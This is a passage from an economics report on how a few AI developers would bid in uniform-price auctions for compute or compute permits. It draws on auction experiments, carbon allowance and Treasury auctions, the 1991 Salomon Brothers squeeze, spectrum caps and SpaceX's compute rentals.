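First bids were higher under uniform pricing, by $10 or more for the expensive cards. List and Lucking-Reiley knew of no theory that predicted this. The higher first bids roughly offset the lower second bids. Revenue didn't differ significantly between the two rules, so a seller couldn't have detected the demand reduction from revenue alone.

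Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions*, could measure shading directly because they told each bidder what the goods were worth. Students at two Pittsburgh universities bid for up to two units against three or five computers, each programmed to bid truthfully for a single unit. A student's two units were worth the same amount, which varied between $0 and $7.50 from auction to auction. As in the earlier two-unit example, the best strategy was to bid the full value for one unit and nothing for the other. A student who bid truthfully for both would give up about a third of the possible profit.

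In the sealed-bid version, 61 percent of second bids were more than five cents below value, compared with 12 percent of first bids. The students had clearly noticed the incentive to shade their second bids, but only eight of the 44 bid close to the best strategy. Six bid more or less truthfully for both units, and fifteen shaded their second bid too little.

The remaining fifteen regularly bid *more* than a unit was worth, even though the instructions warned against it. They often lost nothing by doing so because a lower bid set the price. Partly because of them, the sealed-bid auctions raised nearly $1 more per sale than theory predicted. Such bidders are also a problem for the method Hortaçsu and colleagues used, which treats every bid as the best one available.

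Students did much better in a second version, in which the price rose steadily on a screen and they could see each computer drop out. They won both units in only 1.7 percent of these auctions, compared with 15.3 percent of the sealed-bid ones. Nearly half never made the mistake of pushing up the price with their second bid.

The rising price makes it easier to decide whether to give up a unit. Suppose values run up to $100, each unit is worth $90 to a bidder, and the price has reached $50 with one rival left. If the bidder gives up its second unit now, the auction ends and it gains $40 on the first. If it holds out for both units and the rival drops out before $90, the price will be about $70 on average, so the bidder gains about $20 on each unit, which is also $40. If the rival stays in past $90, the bidder gains nothing. On average, then, the bidder gains less by holding out.

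These results are a point in favor of the Treasury's sealed bids, which don't reveal when rivals have stopped bidding. But much of the protection came from students' difficulty with the calculation, which professional bidders who studied past sales might find much easier.

Kagel and Levin also tested a rising-price version of the Vickrey auction. It removed the demand reduction and gave more of the units to the bidders who valued them most, but it raised less money than the sealed uniform-price auction. The students who overbid may partly explain that difference in revenue.

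In *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multiunit License Auctions*, Goeree, Offerman and Sloof ran experiments with rising-price auctions in which established firms would lose money if a new firm won a license. The established firms could bid high to shut it out, or cut their demand and get their own licenses cheaply. Cutting demand was still common, so the prospect of losing money to a new rival doesn't guarantee aggressive bidding.

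### Carbon allowances

Governments already use uniform-price auctions to sell permits to companies that need them to operate. The European Union, California and a group of northeastern US states sell carbon allowances this way. Each allowance lets its holder emit one ton of carbon dioxide, and governments limit the total number. The northeastern program, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), covers power plants, while the other two also cover heavy industry.

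The EU uses the Treasury's lowest-accepted-bid pricing, but it puts tied bids in random order instead of filling part of each. The American programs have tighter purchase limits than the Treasury's 35 percent. RGGI has limited each bidder and its affiliates to 25 percent of a sale. California has used the same limit for companies that have to hold allowances, and 4 percent for financial firms and other outsiders. Both programs also set a reserve price, while the EU cancels a sale if the price comes out well below the current market price. The EU can do this only because allowances trade every day.

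Bid shading is harder to measure in allowance auctions than in the Treasury's. The programs publish the clearing price and the total amount bid, but not each company's bid schedule, which Hortaçsu and colleagues needed for their estimates. An auction price close to the resale price wouldn't prove that bids were truthful, because traders who expected large emitters to cut their demand at auction would also pay less for allowances in the resale market.

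Weak demand can also cause a low price. In May 2016, buyers took only about a tenth of the current allowances in California and Quebec's joint auction, all at the reserve price. Companies already had plenty of allowances, and a lawsuit was threatening the program, so weak demand explains the result without any shading.

List and Lucking-Reiley thought that demand reduction might be a problem for emission permits in small regional markets. They also cite Catherine Wolfram's 1998 finding that power companies in uniform-price auctions in England and Wales asked for more than their costs on the last units they offered. This is the seller's version of demand reduction, since a higher price on the last unit raises what the company earns on all the others. Many of the bidders for carbon allowances are also power companies, and they are used to repeated auctions. But a typical carbon auction has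 dozens of bidders. A company that buys too few allowances can also usually get more from another holder or use some it saved from an earlier year, whereas unused computing time can't be saved.

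## How bidding changes when the buyers are a few AI developers

An AI developer would have far fewer rivals than a company bidding for carbon allowances, and fewer alternatives if it lost. Having fewer alternatives should lead it to bid more, although it can bid less and still win when it has few rivals. The table compares the two kinds of auction and gives the likely effect of each difference on developers' bids.

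| Feature | Treasury notes | Frontier compute | Effect on developers' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bidders | 26 primary dealers, plus many funds | About five developers or five cloud companies | Lower, especially for later units |
| Duty to bid | Primary dealers have one | None | Lower, because nothing stops the price from falling |
| Close substitutes | Other Treasury securities | Other chips, but nothing for a permit | Higher for the first units, more shading on later ones |
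| Frequency of sales | Monthly for two-year notes | Up to the seller | Higher if sales are rare |
| Resale | Huge daily market | Private deals | Lower, because unwanted compute is hard to sell |
| Trading before the sale | Reveals the likely price | Short-term rents only | Lower, because overpaying is a bigger risk |

### Who would bid

The Treasury Department (2026) surveyed all 26 primary dealers in April about auction sizes, but those dealers are no longer the main buyers. On average across twelve sales of two-year notes, indirect bidders won 65.7 percent and direct bidders won 22.8 percent (*Bond Market Update*, 2025), which leaves about 11.5 percent for the dealers.

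Frontier compute has few large users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
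| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

These five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing which posts and ads people see. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 percent, but their compute was growing faster than the industry's. If they started at 20 percent and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the trend seems unlikely to last that long.

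Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use.

Who bids would depend on what the government sells. Permits to use compute would attract developers, while permits to own or build it would mostly attract cloud companies. In the second case, Google might bid partly to serve Anthropic, which is both its customer and its rival.

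### Applying the shading formula

In the straight-line model, n equal bidders each shade their last unit by ΛQ/(n − 2), where ΛQ is the drop in value between the first unit sold and the last. With total demand held fixed, four bidders shade by ΛQ/2, nine times as much as the ΛQ/18 for twenty bidders. If values fall from $100 million for the first block to $60 million for the last, as in the earlier table, four bidders shade by $20 million and pay $40 million per block, while twenty shade by about $2.2 million and pay almost $58 million.

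Experiments support the direction of this effect, though not necessarily its exact size. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) found significantly less demand reduction when there were more bidders or more units. Ausubel and colleagues cite sports-card auctions in which adding bidders reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

Equal bidders shade equally, so the formula can't show compute going to the wrong company. Suppose instead that the five developers are the only bidders, and that each one's demand is in proportion to the compute it used at the end of 2025. The value of another block now falls at a different rate for each developer, ρᵢ, and each has its own effect on the price:

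μᵢ = 1 / Σ 1/(ρⱼ + μⱼ), summing over all the other developers j

The largest developer has the smallest group of rivals to take blocks from, so it has the largest effect on the price. It also saves the most when the price falls. Solving the five equations together gives these results:

| Developer | Share with truthful bids | Share when all shade | Value of its last block ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
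| OpenAI | 28% | 26% | 64 |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 24% | 62 |
| Anthropic | 19% | 20% | 58 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | 18% | 56 |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 12% | 52 |

The price is about $44 million, compared with $47 million for five equal bidders. OpenAI stops buying when another block is still worth $64 million to it, while SpaceXAI keeps buying until a block is worth only $52 million to it, so moving one block from SpaceXAI to OpenAI would create about $12 million of value. If every developer bid truthfully, the last block each one bought would be worth $60 million to it.

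Differences between bidders other than size also matter. *Market Power and Welfare in Asymmetric Divisible Good Auctions* (2016) models two groups of bidders and finds that the group with better information, lower transaction costs and a more concentrated membership has more market power. A developer that also ran a cloud business could have at least the first two advantages, partly because it would see what other companies were renting.

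The straight-line model may also predict too high a price. Yoon (2024), in *Uniform price auction with quantity constraints*, studies bidders that differ from one another but each value every unit the same, up to some maximum quantity. If no bidder can use the whole supply, the only equilibrium has a low price. This seems likely in a large sale of compute, since each developer has limited electricity and limited building space ready for chips.

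Small outside buyers would greatly limit how far the developers could push down the price. If these buyers made up half of total demand and bid truthfully, the same five developers could lower it only to about $57.5 million. Half is roughly the outsiders' actual share of AI compute, or a little less. A government that let only approved frontier developers bid would lose most of this protection.

Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, according to company disclosures reported by Epoch AI. The top five Treasury bidders took a similar share in the 1990s, so concentration alone doesn't explain why compute is a harder case than Treasury debt. The bigger difference is probably that ΛQ is small for notes and larger for compute, since a developer presumably runs its most valuable work first and fills the remaining chips with less urgent jobs. The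 size of any shading depends on how quickly the value of additional chips falls, which is an open question.

### Backstops, substitutes and resale

The Treasury Department expects primary dealers to bid for a proportional share of every auction at "reasonably competitive prices". With 26 dealers, an equal share would be a little under 4 percent, or about $2.7 billion in the two-year sale of 23 June 2026. Together the dealers' bids can cover the whole offering, so a large fund that cuts its demand can push the price down only as far as those bids. The outside buyers limit the price drop in the same way in the four-block example. Developers have no such duty to bid, and a startup that expected to lose might not take part.

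A Treasury bidder that wins nothing can buy a very similar note the same afternoon. Developers have some substitutes too. Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD chips, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Building it took "years of significant investment", so a smaller developer may be tied to one kind of chip. Google gets about three quarters of its compute from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, whereas the other big cloud companies mostly use Nvidia's. In an auction of Nvidia chips, Google could drop out early and leave the others with one fewer rival.

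The only substitute for a permit under a strict cap is getting more out of the chips a company already has, so developers would pay a lot for their first permits. But their rivals would also keep buying as the price rose, which would give a large bidder more effect on the price and more reason to shade its bids for additional permits.

The less often the seller holds auctions, the longer a losing bidder must wait for another chance. Someone who misses June's two-year notes can bid for July's. A developer that lost an annual permit auction might fall a year behind, so it should bid more in that auction than it would in one of twelve monthly sales. Bidders would learn more about likely prices from monthly sales, but the same few companies would also have more chances to settle into dividing the supply among themselves.

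Compute can be rented out again after the first deal. SpaceX, for example, rented Anthropic the Colossus 1 site, which SpaceX's own AI developer, xAI, had been using. Forlini puts the two companies' deals from May to October 2026 at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. By December, some startups were quietly trying to get rid of servers they had rented, brokers told The Information for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. But these deals are private, and no two contracts for building AI data centers look quite the same, according to The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power*, so a developer can't count on a quick sale at a known price.

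Easier resale would make demand reduction less profitable. In the four-block example, developer A left its third block to B to keep the price at $60 million. A trader who expected A to pay $75 million for a block after the auction would bid more than $60 million for it. But this would be a big risk for a trader with only one or two possible customers, since A might guess the plan and refuse to pay.

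Treasury bidders also get a good idea of the price beforehand from the when-issued market. However, Fleming, Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Intraday Price Pressure and Order Flow Around U.S. Treasury Auctions*, use 33 years of data to show that yields rise in the hours before an auction and fall back afterward. There is no comparable market for large, multi-year blocks of compute. Without an advance price, a developer would worry more about overpaying. It would also have more trouble estimating how much its own demand affected the price, so it might shade its bids less skillfully.

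### What a chip is worth, and to whom

Most buyers of a two-year note care mainly about the price they could sell it for later. Economists call this a common value because the note is worth the same to everyone, though each bidder can only estimate how much. A private value depends on the bidder's own plans, and learning what others think wouldn't change it. Treasury bidders have some private reasons to want a particular note, but the value these add is usually small compared with the note's price.

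Common values lead to the winner's curse. Suppose a seller offers one block of compute that would earn the same amount for any of five developers, but none of them knows that amount. Each developer's estimate is off by up to $20 million in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. On average, the highest estimate will be about $13 million too high and the second highest about $7 million too high. If each developer bids its estimate and the highest losing bid sets the price, the winner loses about $7 million on average.

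With twenty developers bidding for the one block, the average loss rises to about $16 million, because the top two estimates are likely to be further above the true value. Extra bidders give each developer less power over the price but more reason to bid cautiously. Caution matters less when many bidders win. If ten of the twenty won a block each, the price would come from an estimate near the middle, which is about right on average.

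A developer's value for compute is partly private, because it depends on how many customers are waiting, how efficient the developer's software is, and what it wants to train. It also depends on how much better AI will get with more compute, which every developer has to guess. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and running finished models. Current sales help a developer judge the value of running its models, but the value of research compute depends much more on that guess.

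Revenue figures don't show what the next chip is worth to a developer either. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion, or a little over two dollars for every dollar of compute. That ratio is an average over everything the company did, including research that hadn't paid off yet, so the next chip could be worth much more or much less.

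Developers' estimates could also all be too high or too low at the same time, if each has seen the same promising results and assumed that the trend will continue. Lowering a bid to allow for the winner's curse helps only with the part of the error that rivals don't share. One developer may also privately find that larger models have stopped improving and bid low. A rival that hasn't learned this will then win more compute than it expected, at a price that looks like a bargain.

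Shading also does more harm when bidders value the good differently. If notes were worth exactly the same to everyone, shading would only move money from the seller to the bidders. It wouldn't matter who got the notes, which is why Ausubel and colleagues leave that case out of their efficiency results. Compute is worth more to some developers than to others, so shading can waste it by sending it to the wrong one.

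### Needing a minimum number of chips

All the bidders so far have valued each additional block less than the one before. A developer planning a training run may instead get no value from its blocks until it has enough chips to finish the run in a reasonable time.

Suppose a developer D joins the four-block example. D needs three blocks to train its model, so three are worth $246 million to it and one or two are worth nothing. The definition of truthful bidding does not work for D, because its values are zero for the first block, zero for the second and $246 million for the third. The auction accepts the highest bids first, so a single bid of $246 million would win D one block. The closest D can come to an honest bid is the average, $82 million for each of the three blocks.

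If A and B bid truthfully, the highest bids are A's 100, B's 95 and A's 90, followed by D's three bids of 82. D wins one block. The price is $82 million under either pricing rule, and D loses the full amount because it can't use the block. The block would have been worth $80 million to A, which bid slightly less than D.

D couldn't fix this by bidding more. To win three blocks, it would have to outbid B's 95 and pay $285 million for compute worth $246 million.

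D doesn't know its rivals' bids, so it has to weigh this loss against the chance of a gain. If A and B want only one block between them, D will win three blocks at the outside buyers' price of $60 million each and gain $66 million. Since the bad case costs it $82 million, bidding $82 million a block makes sense only if D thinks the good case is more than about 55 percent likely.

D would do better to bid $79 million. It would still win all three blocks in the good case, and in the bad case A's third bid of $80 million would beat it, so D would lose nothing. But D can't be sure that $79 million is safe, because if A's third block were worth $78 million, D would again end up with one useless block. The lower D bids, the less often this happens and the less D loses when it does, so a careful developer might bid far below $82 million or stay out.

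None of this is an attempt to lower the price. D would pay the same $82 million for its useless block in a pay-as-bid auction, and it would have reason for caution even if its bids had no effect on what anyone paid. A regulator that saw D bid $65 million might suspect it of using its market power when it was only protecting itself. Resale would reduce the risk: if D could sell its block to an outside buyer for $60 million, it would lose $22 million instead of $82 million. (Bids for whole packages are another remedy, which needs different auction rules.)

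Uniform-price auctions also lose a guarantee of efficiency when developers need a minimum amount of compute. *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (2012) proves that, if no unit is worth more to a bidder than the one before it, equilibrium outcomes capture at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the possible value. This holds when bidders know one another's values and avoid obviously bad bids. When they are uncertain about those values, the guarantee drops to about a quarter. With minimum needs, the auction can produce no value at all. For example, if two developers each need three of the four blocks for sale and each bids 100, 80 and 60, they get two blocks each and neither can train its model.

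How much this matters depends on how much compute a bidder already has. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. It also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A company of that size can use almost any number of extra chips. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were even looking for data centers of 20 to 30 megawatts, a tenth or less of the capacity at Colossus 1, while they waited for much larger sites (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*).

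The risk of winning too little is therefore greatest for a newcomer that gets all its compute at the auction. It would also be serious for an established developer if the government required permits for chips the developer already had.

### Bidders that run out of money

A bidder can't bid more than it is able to pay, even if the compute is worth more to it. Suppose A's investors let it spend $180 million in the four-block example. If it bid truthfully for three blocks, it would owe $225 million under highest-losing-bid pricing. It doesn't know the price in advance, so the safe choice is to bid for only two blocks, at $100 million and $90 million, because it would then owe at most $180 million. B then wins the other two, and the price is $60 million per block.

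The seller sees the same bids and gets the same $240 million as when A cut its demand on purpose, so it can't tell whether A was saving money or had run out. Budget limits and deliberate demand cuts can also occur together. *Auctioning Corporate Bonds* (2023) models a uniform-price auction in which bidders have budget and risk limits, and finds that they still bid lower when they have more influence over the stop-out yield.

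These limits could matter a great deal for frontier developers. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). At its second-quarter pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $46 billion. Revenue has been growing very fast, but many customers can leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud compute even if it doesn't use it (Herrera and Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). A lender might well refuse to finance another large bid even if Anthropic was right about what the chips would earn.

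A startup's largest rivals have more money. The biggest cloud and technology companies were on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Google was planning to raise another $80 billion for AI (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)). If a block of compute is worth $100 million to a startup that can raise only $60 million, and $80 million to Google, Google will win it, because bids depend on access to capital as well as on value.

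Treasury bidders face limits too. Fleming and colleagues find that yields rise more before an auction when dealers have less room to take on risk. But a dealer can usually borrow most of a note's price by pledging the note itself, and the lender knows what it could sell the note for. An AI developer with a half-finished training run has much poorer collateral to offer.

Outside financing can also raise a bid above what the compute is worth to the developer. Forlini lists potential infrastructure financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom supplies AI chips, so it may gain from a purchase even if Anthropic barely breaks even on it. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, and the prospectus warns that they may learn about its compute needs and use that information. In an auction,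 Google could bid against a developer whose spending limit it had helped to set.

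## Buying compute to keep it from rivals

A well-funded bidder such as Google might also pay for compute it has little use for, to keep a rival from getting it. The profit a bidder protects in this way is the compute's foreclosure value. The US Department of Justice (2013) used the term in a filing to the Federal Communications Commission, which auctions radio spectrum to mobile phone carriers. The department wrote that a large carrier's bid reflects both "use value", the revenue it can earn with the spectrum, and the benefit of "preventing rivals from improving their services". A carrier might even buy spectrum and leave it unused. Foreclosure value is likely to be highest where a few companies earn large margins, since a rival with more capacity could force prices down.

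### Four blocks when A fears B

In the four-block example, A gained $25 million by bidding for two blocks instead of three and letting B have a second one. That figure leaves out the effect on A of what B would do with the block. If B used it to improve a model that took customers from A, and A lost more than $25 million in profit as a result, A would no longer want to cut its demand.

The table shows A's choice under highest-losing-bid pricing when B bids truthfully. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and A's gains are net of any profit it loses to B.

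| Use value of A's third block | A's loss if B gets a second block | A's gain from buying two | A's gain from buying three | A buys | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 70 | 45 | 2 | 60 |
| 80 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 3 | 75 |
| 50 | 0 | 70 | 15 | 2 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 75 |

In the second row, A's fear of B cancels out its demand reduction, so A wins three blocks and B wins one, as they would with truthful bids. The third block goes to A, which can earn more with it than B can.

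In the last row, A's third block still adds $105 million to its bill. A gets only $50 million of use from the block but also avoids a $60 million loss, so it comes out $5 million ahead. B would have gotten $75 million of use from the block, so $25 million of use value is lost.

The seller couldn't tell the second row from the last, because in both cases A could bid $100 million, $90 million and $80 million. Those are the bids A would make if it were truthful and its third block were worth $80 million in use.

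Comparing the price with a good estimate of the truthful price might not reveal the problem either. If A's third block is worth $50 million in use and both developers bid their use values, each wins two blocks at $60 million. Now suppose B expects to win only one block and doesn't bid for a second. A can't see B's sealed bid, so it bids $80 million for a third block to keep it from B. A wins three blocks and the price is still $60 million, even though A has bid $30 million more than its use value for one block and B has left out a $75 million bid.

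### When value depends on who else would win

A unit of compute's value to a bidder may depend on who would get it otherwise. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, survey the theory of auctions in which losers care who wins. They point out that in such auctions a bidder's value isn't well defined until we know what the bidder expects the others to do.

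One of their examples has three bidders and a single item, sold at the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is a block of compute that would earn any of three developers $50 million. The first two are close rivals, and each would lose $40 million if the other won but only $10 million if the third developer won. The third would lose $20 million if either of them won.

If the first two developers each see the other as the likely winner, both bid $90 million. The third won't bid above $70 million, so one of the first two wins at $90 million. But if everyone expects the third developer to win, the first two bid only $60 million each, and the third wins at $60 million. Both outcomes are equilibria, and no developer shades its bid in either. The seller gets $30 million more in the first only because the developers have different expectations about who will win.

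Companies that want to keep compute from a rival may also try to let someone else pay for it. Suppose two established developers have no use for a block, and a newcomer could earn $30 million with it while costing each of them $50 million. Either would pay $30 million to keep the newcomer out, but each would rather the other did. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that at least one of the two will sometimes stay away from the auction in the hope that the other will outbid the newcomer. The problem is easier to solve with two blocks for sale, because each established developer can buy one.

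They also consider a uniform-price auction of four identical blocks, in which five companies may each buy up to two. Suppose a company earns $40 million with one block if three companies are in the market, and $100 million with two blocks if there are only two. Giving up the second block would cost a company $60 million, but a newcomer would pay at most $40 million to enter. Two companies therefore buy everything at $40 million per block. The seller could have ensured a third competitor by packaging the compute as one double block and two single ones, with a limit of one package per company. Selling compute in small, flexible units, as the Treasury sells its debt, can make it easier for a few companies to end up with all of it.

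A reserve price can create a gap in these bids. Suppose two developers would each lose $20 million if the other won, and the reserve is $60 million. In one of Jehiel and Moldovanu's models, a developer that values the block at $59 million doesn't make a serious bid, while one that values it at $61 million bids $81 million. The developer with the lower value is deciding whether to buy a block that might otherwise go unsold. Once a developer has decided to bid, lowering its bid slightly matters only if that would hand the block to its rival, so it adds the $20 million loss to its bid. A regulator that saw no bids between $60 million and $80 million therefore shouldn't conclude that nobody valued the block at those amounts.

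Resale may not correct a bad allocation. In another model they describe, the same company ends up with the item no matter who gets it first, and that company may not be the one that would produce the most value overall. They suggest that a seller may do better to allocate the item well and then restrict resale. Because Plan A's permits would be freely tradable, a large developer could buy permits after the auction that it couldn't win during it.

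All of this assumes that winning a block keeps compute from a rival. In today's market, B could rent chips from someone else, so A would have to outbid it repeatedly. Under a strict cap on permits, B would have no other source, so foreclosure is a bigger concern for permits than for ordinary computing time.

### Salomon Brothers and the two-year note

Treasury bidders don't usually lose money when a rival wins, but they can if one buyer gets nearly everything. Salomon Brothers, a large securities dealer, caused such losses in 1991, when Treasury auctions were still pay-as-bid.

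The Treasury limited each bidder's award to 35 percent of an issue, but at first it recognized larger bids. Bidding for more helped a bidder get a larger award when the Treasury scaled back bids at the stop-out yield. In July 1990, Salomon bid for more than 100 percent of a Resolution Funding Corporation bond issue. The Treasury then stopped recognizing any amount above 35 percent that a bidder requested at a single yield.

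Salomon got around the new rule by bidding in customers' names without their permission, according to the *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992) by the Treasury Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. In February 1991, when the Treasury offered $9 billion of five-year notes, Salomon bid $3.15 billion in its own name and the same amount in each of two customers' names. The bids totaled 105 percent of the issue. The Treasury filled 54 percent of each, so Salomon got about 57 percent of the notes. Another unauthorized bid, for $1 billion of 30-year bonds, was supposedly a practical joke on a salesperson that a clerk submitted by mistake.

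One of the false bids in the five-year auction was in the name of a firm related to S.G. Warburg, a dealer that had also bid. The Treasury accepted both bids while it looked into the connection. In April it wrote to the firm that it would treat the two as one bidder, and sent a copy to Paul Mozer, a managing director at Salomon. Mozer showed the letter to his superiors, which by Salomon's account was how they learned of the false bid. Salomon didn't tell the authorities until August.

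In the meantime, Salomon bid in the 22 May auction of two-year notes. It asked for $4.2 billion for itself, just under the limit of $4.287 billion, but didn't report that it had already arranged to buy $590 million of the same notes. It also submitted a $2 billion bid for a customer that had authorized only $1.5 billion, and kept the other $500 million. Its own total was therefore about $5.3 billion, or 43 percent of the issue. Salomon and its customers together bought 94 percent.

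Many traders had sold these notes in the when-issued market before they owned any, and they had to deliver that exact issue on 31 May. Those who hadn't bought enough at the auction were caught in a "short squeeze" and had to pay a high price for the notes or borrow them. To borrow notes, a trader lends cash to their owner and accepts a lower interest rate when the notes are scarce. Salomon generally borrowed cash against its notes at one to two percentage points below the normal rate. On $1 billion, a saving of 1.5 points is worth about $41,000 a day.

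The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* in the antitrust case against Salomon alleges that the firm and others agreed in June 1991 to limit how many notes they would sell or lend. For several weeks, they controlled essentially all the notes that traders could have borrowed.

On 18 August, the Treasury barred Salomon from its auctions. Later that day, after the firm's board had acted, the Treasury let Salomon bid for itself again but not for customers. Salomon replaced its chairman and vice chairman, and in May 1992 it agreed to pay $290 million, including $100 million for a fund to compensate victims. The antitrust part was $27.5 million, which the Department of Justice said would be the most any defendant had paid the government in an antitrust case.

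The authorities also began spot-checking customer bids and made plans to have customers confirm awards of more than $500 million. (The threshold is now $2 billion, according to the Treasury Department.) They let more brokers submit bids for customers and raised the limit on noncompetitive bids for notes and bonds from $1 million to $5 million. The Treasury also promised to issue more of any security that stayed in acutely short supply, whatever the reason. This made squeezes much less attractive, but a government could do the same with compute permits only if it had held some back or was willing to break its own cap.

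In May, Salomon bid a yield of 6.81 percent when the notes were trading at about 6.83 percent, so it offered roughly $38,000 above the market price per $100 million of notes. A seller concerned only with price would have had no reason to complain.

### Limits on spectrum holdings

Mobile phone carriers are a closer comparison for AI developers, because they buy spectrum to compete for customers. Until 2003, the FCC set a fixed cap on how much spectrum one carrier could hold in an area, and it then switched to reviewing holdings case by case. In its 2013 filing, the Department of Justice asked for clear rules to ensure that smaller national networks could get low-frequency spectrum, which travels farther and penetrates buildings better. In a later filing, the department cited FCC figures showing that the two leading carriers held 73 percent of that spectrum.

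The Department of Justice also suggested that the largest carriers should have to prove they needed more spectrum. Without compelling evidence that they used their existing spectrum efficiently and were still short of capacity, it would expect rivals to have a better use for any more. In a letter, the Department of Justice (2014) called foreclosure "not merely theoretical", but it based this on the industry's high margins, few competitors and scarce input. Those conditions make foreclosure more likely but don't show that any carrier had done it.

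ITIF (2015), a technology policy think tank, replied that AT&T and Verizon were the carriers most short of spectrum and were using it rather than hoarding it. A carrier could need spectrum and also be glad that a rival didn't get it. But if ITIF was right, a strict limit would have kept spectrum from the companies with the most traffic to carry.

The FCC reserved some licenses in its next low-frequency auction for carriers that held little such spectrum. When the auction ended in 2017, T-Mobile had spent about $8 billion, AT&T had spent less than $1 billion, and Verizon had won nothing. The two largest carriers evidently weren't willing to pay whatever it took to keep spectrum from T-Mobile. They might have been without the reserved licenses, which made it much harder to shut T-Mobile out.

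Evidence on how much this matters in practice is scarce. Ershov and Salant (2025), in *Auctions and Mobile Market Competition*, collected data on 4G auctions in 23 European countries partly because so little research had measured how spectrum auctions affect competition. Foreclosure value is hard to measure from bids because, as in the four-block example, a carrier that needs spectrum and one that wants to keep it from a rival can bid the same amount.

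### A developer that rents to its rivals

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has twice rented compute to competitors, which we wouldn't expect if AI developers placed a high value on keeping compute from one another. Anthropic's fees for Colossus 1 rise to $1.25 billion a month (Alderson, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, 2026). In June 2026, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029 (Tech Times, *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity*, 2026). By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from these rentals (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026).

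Anthropic pays SpaceX about $5,700 per chip per month, and Google pays about $8,400, probably for newer chips. If SpaceX cared only about profit, each rent had to cover what it could have earned by using the chip itself plus what it expected to lose by helping a competitor, which is the chip's foreclosure value. The foreclosure value of a Colossus 1 chip was therefore less than $5,700 a month.

It may have been much less, because SpaceX had little to lose. It was the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, and most of the customers a stronger Anthropic might win were presumably using models from companies other than SpaceX. SpaceX also had trouble using the site for Grok because of delays in the connection to two other campuses more than 10 miles away and a mixture of chip types, according to a Bloomberg report that Constantin (2026) cites in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to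 Anthropic*.

Alderson mentions two other possible motives. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was in a legal battle with OpenAI, and supplying Anthropic would put pressure on OpenAI. Google was a major shareholder in SpaceX, which was about to go public, so Google stood to gain if SpaceX looked more valuable. Alderson also thinks a real shortage of chips explains a good part of the deals. If the first motive mattered, SpaceX was helping one rival partly to hurt another, which foreclosure theory also allows for.

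Google is a better test because it has far more to lose. It rents chips to Anthropic even though Claude competes with its own Gemini models. But Google owns part of Anthropic, so it recovers some of the profit it loses when Anthropic gets stronger. Neither case shows whether OpenAI or Google would outbid a rival in which it had no stake.

A supplier can also withdraw its compute. According to Alderson, either side can cancel the SpaceX deals on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, says Google can cancel starting in 2027. If Grok caught up with Claude, SpaceX would have more reason to take its chips back, and Anthropic would have three months to replace them. Owning permits outright would protect a developer better.

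### Which limits would work for compute

When the Treasury counts a bidder's existing position toward the 35 percent limit, it ignores similar securities, which makes sense because a squeeze involves a single issue. A compute seller would need to count all comparable chips, because otherwise a developer could stay within the limit at every auction and still build up a dominant share.

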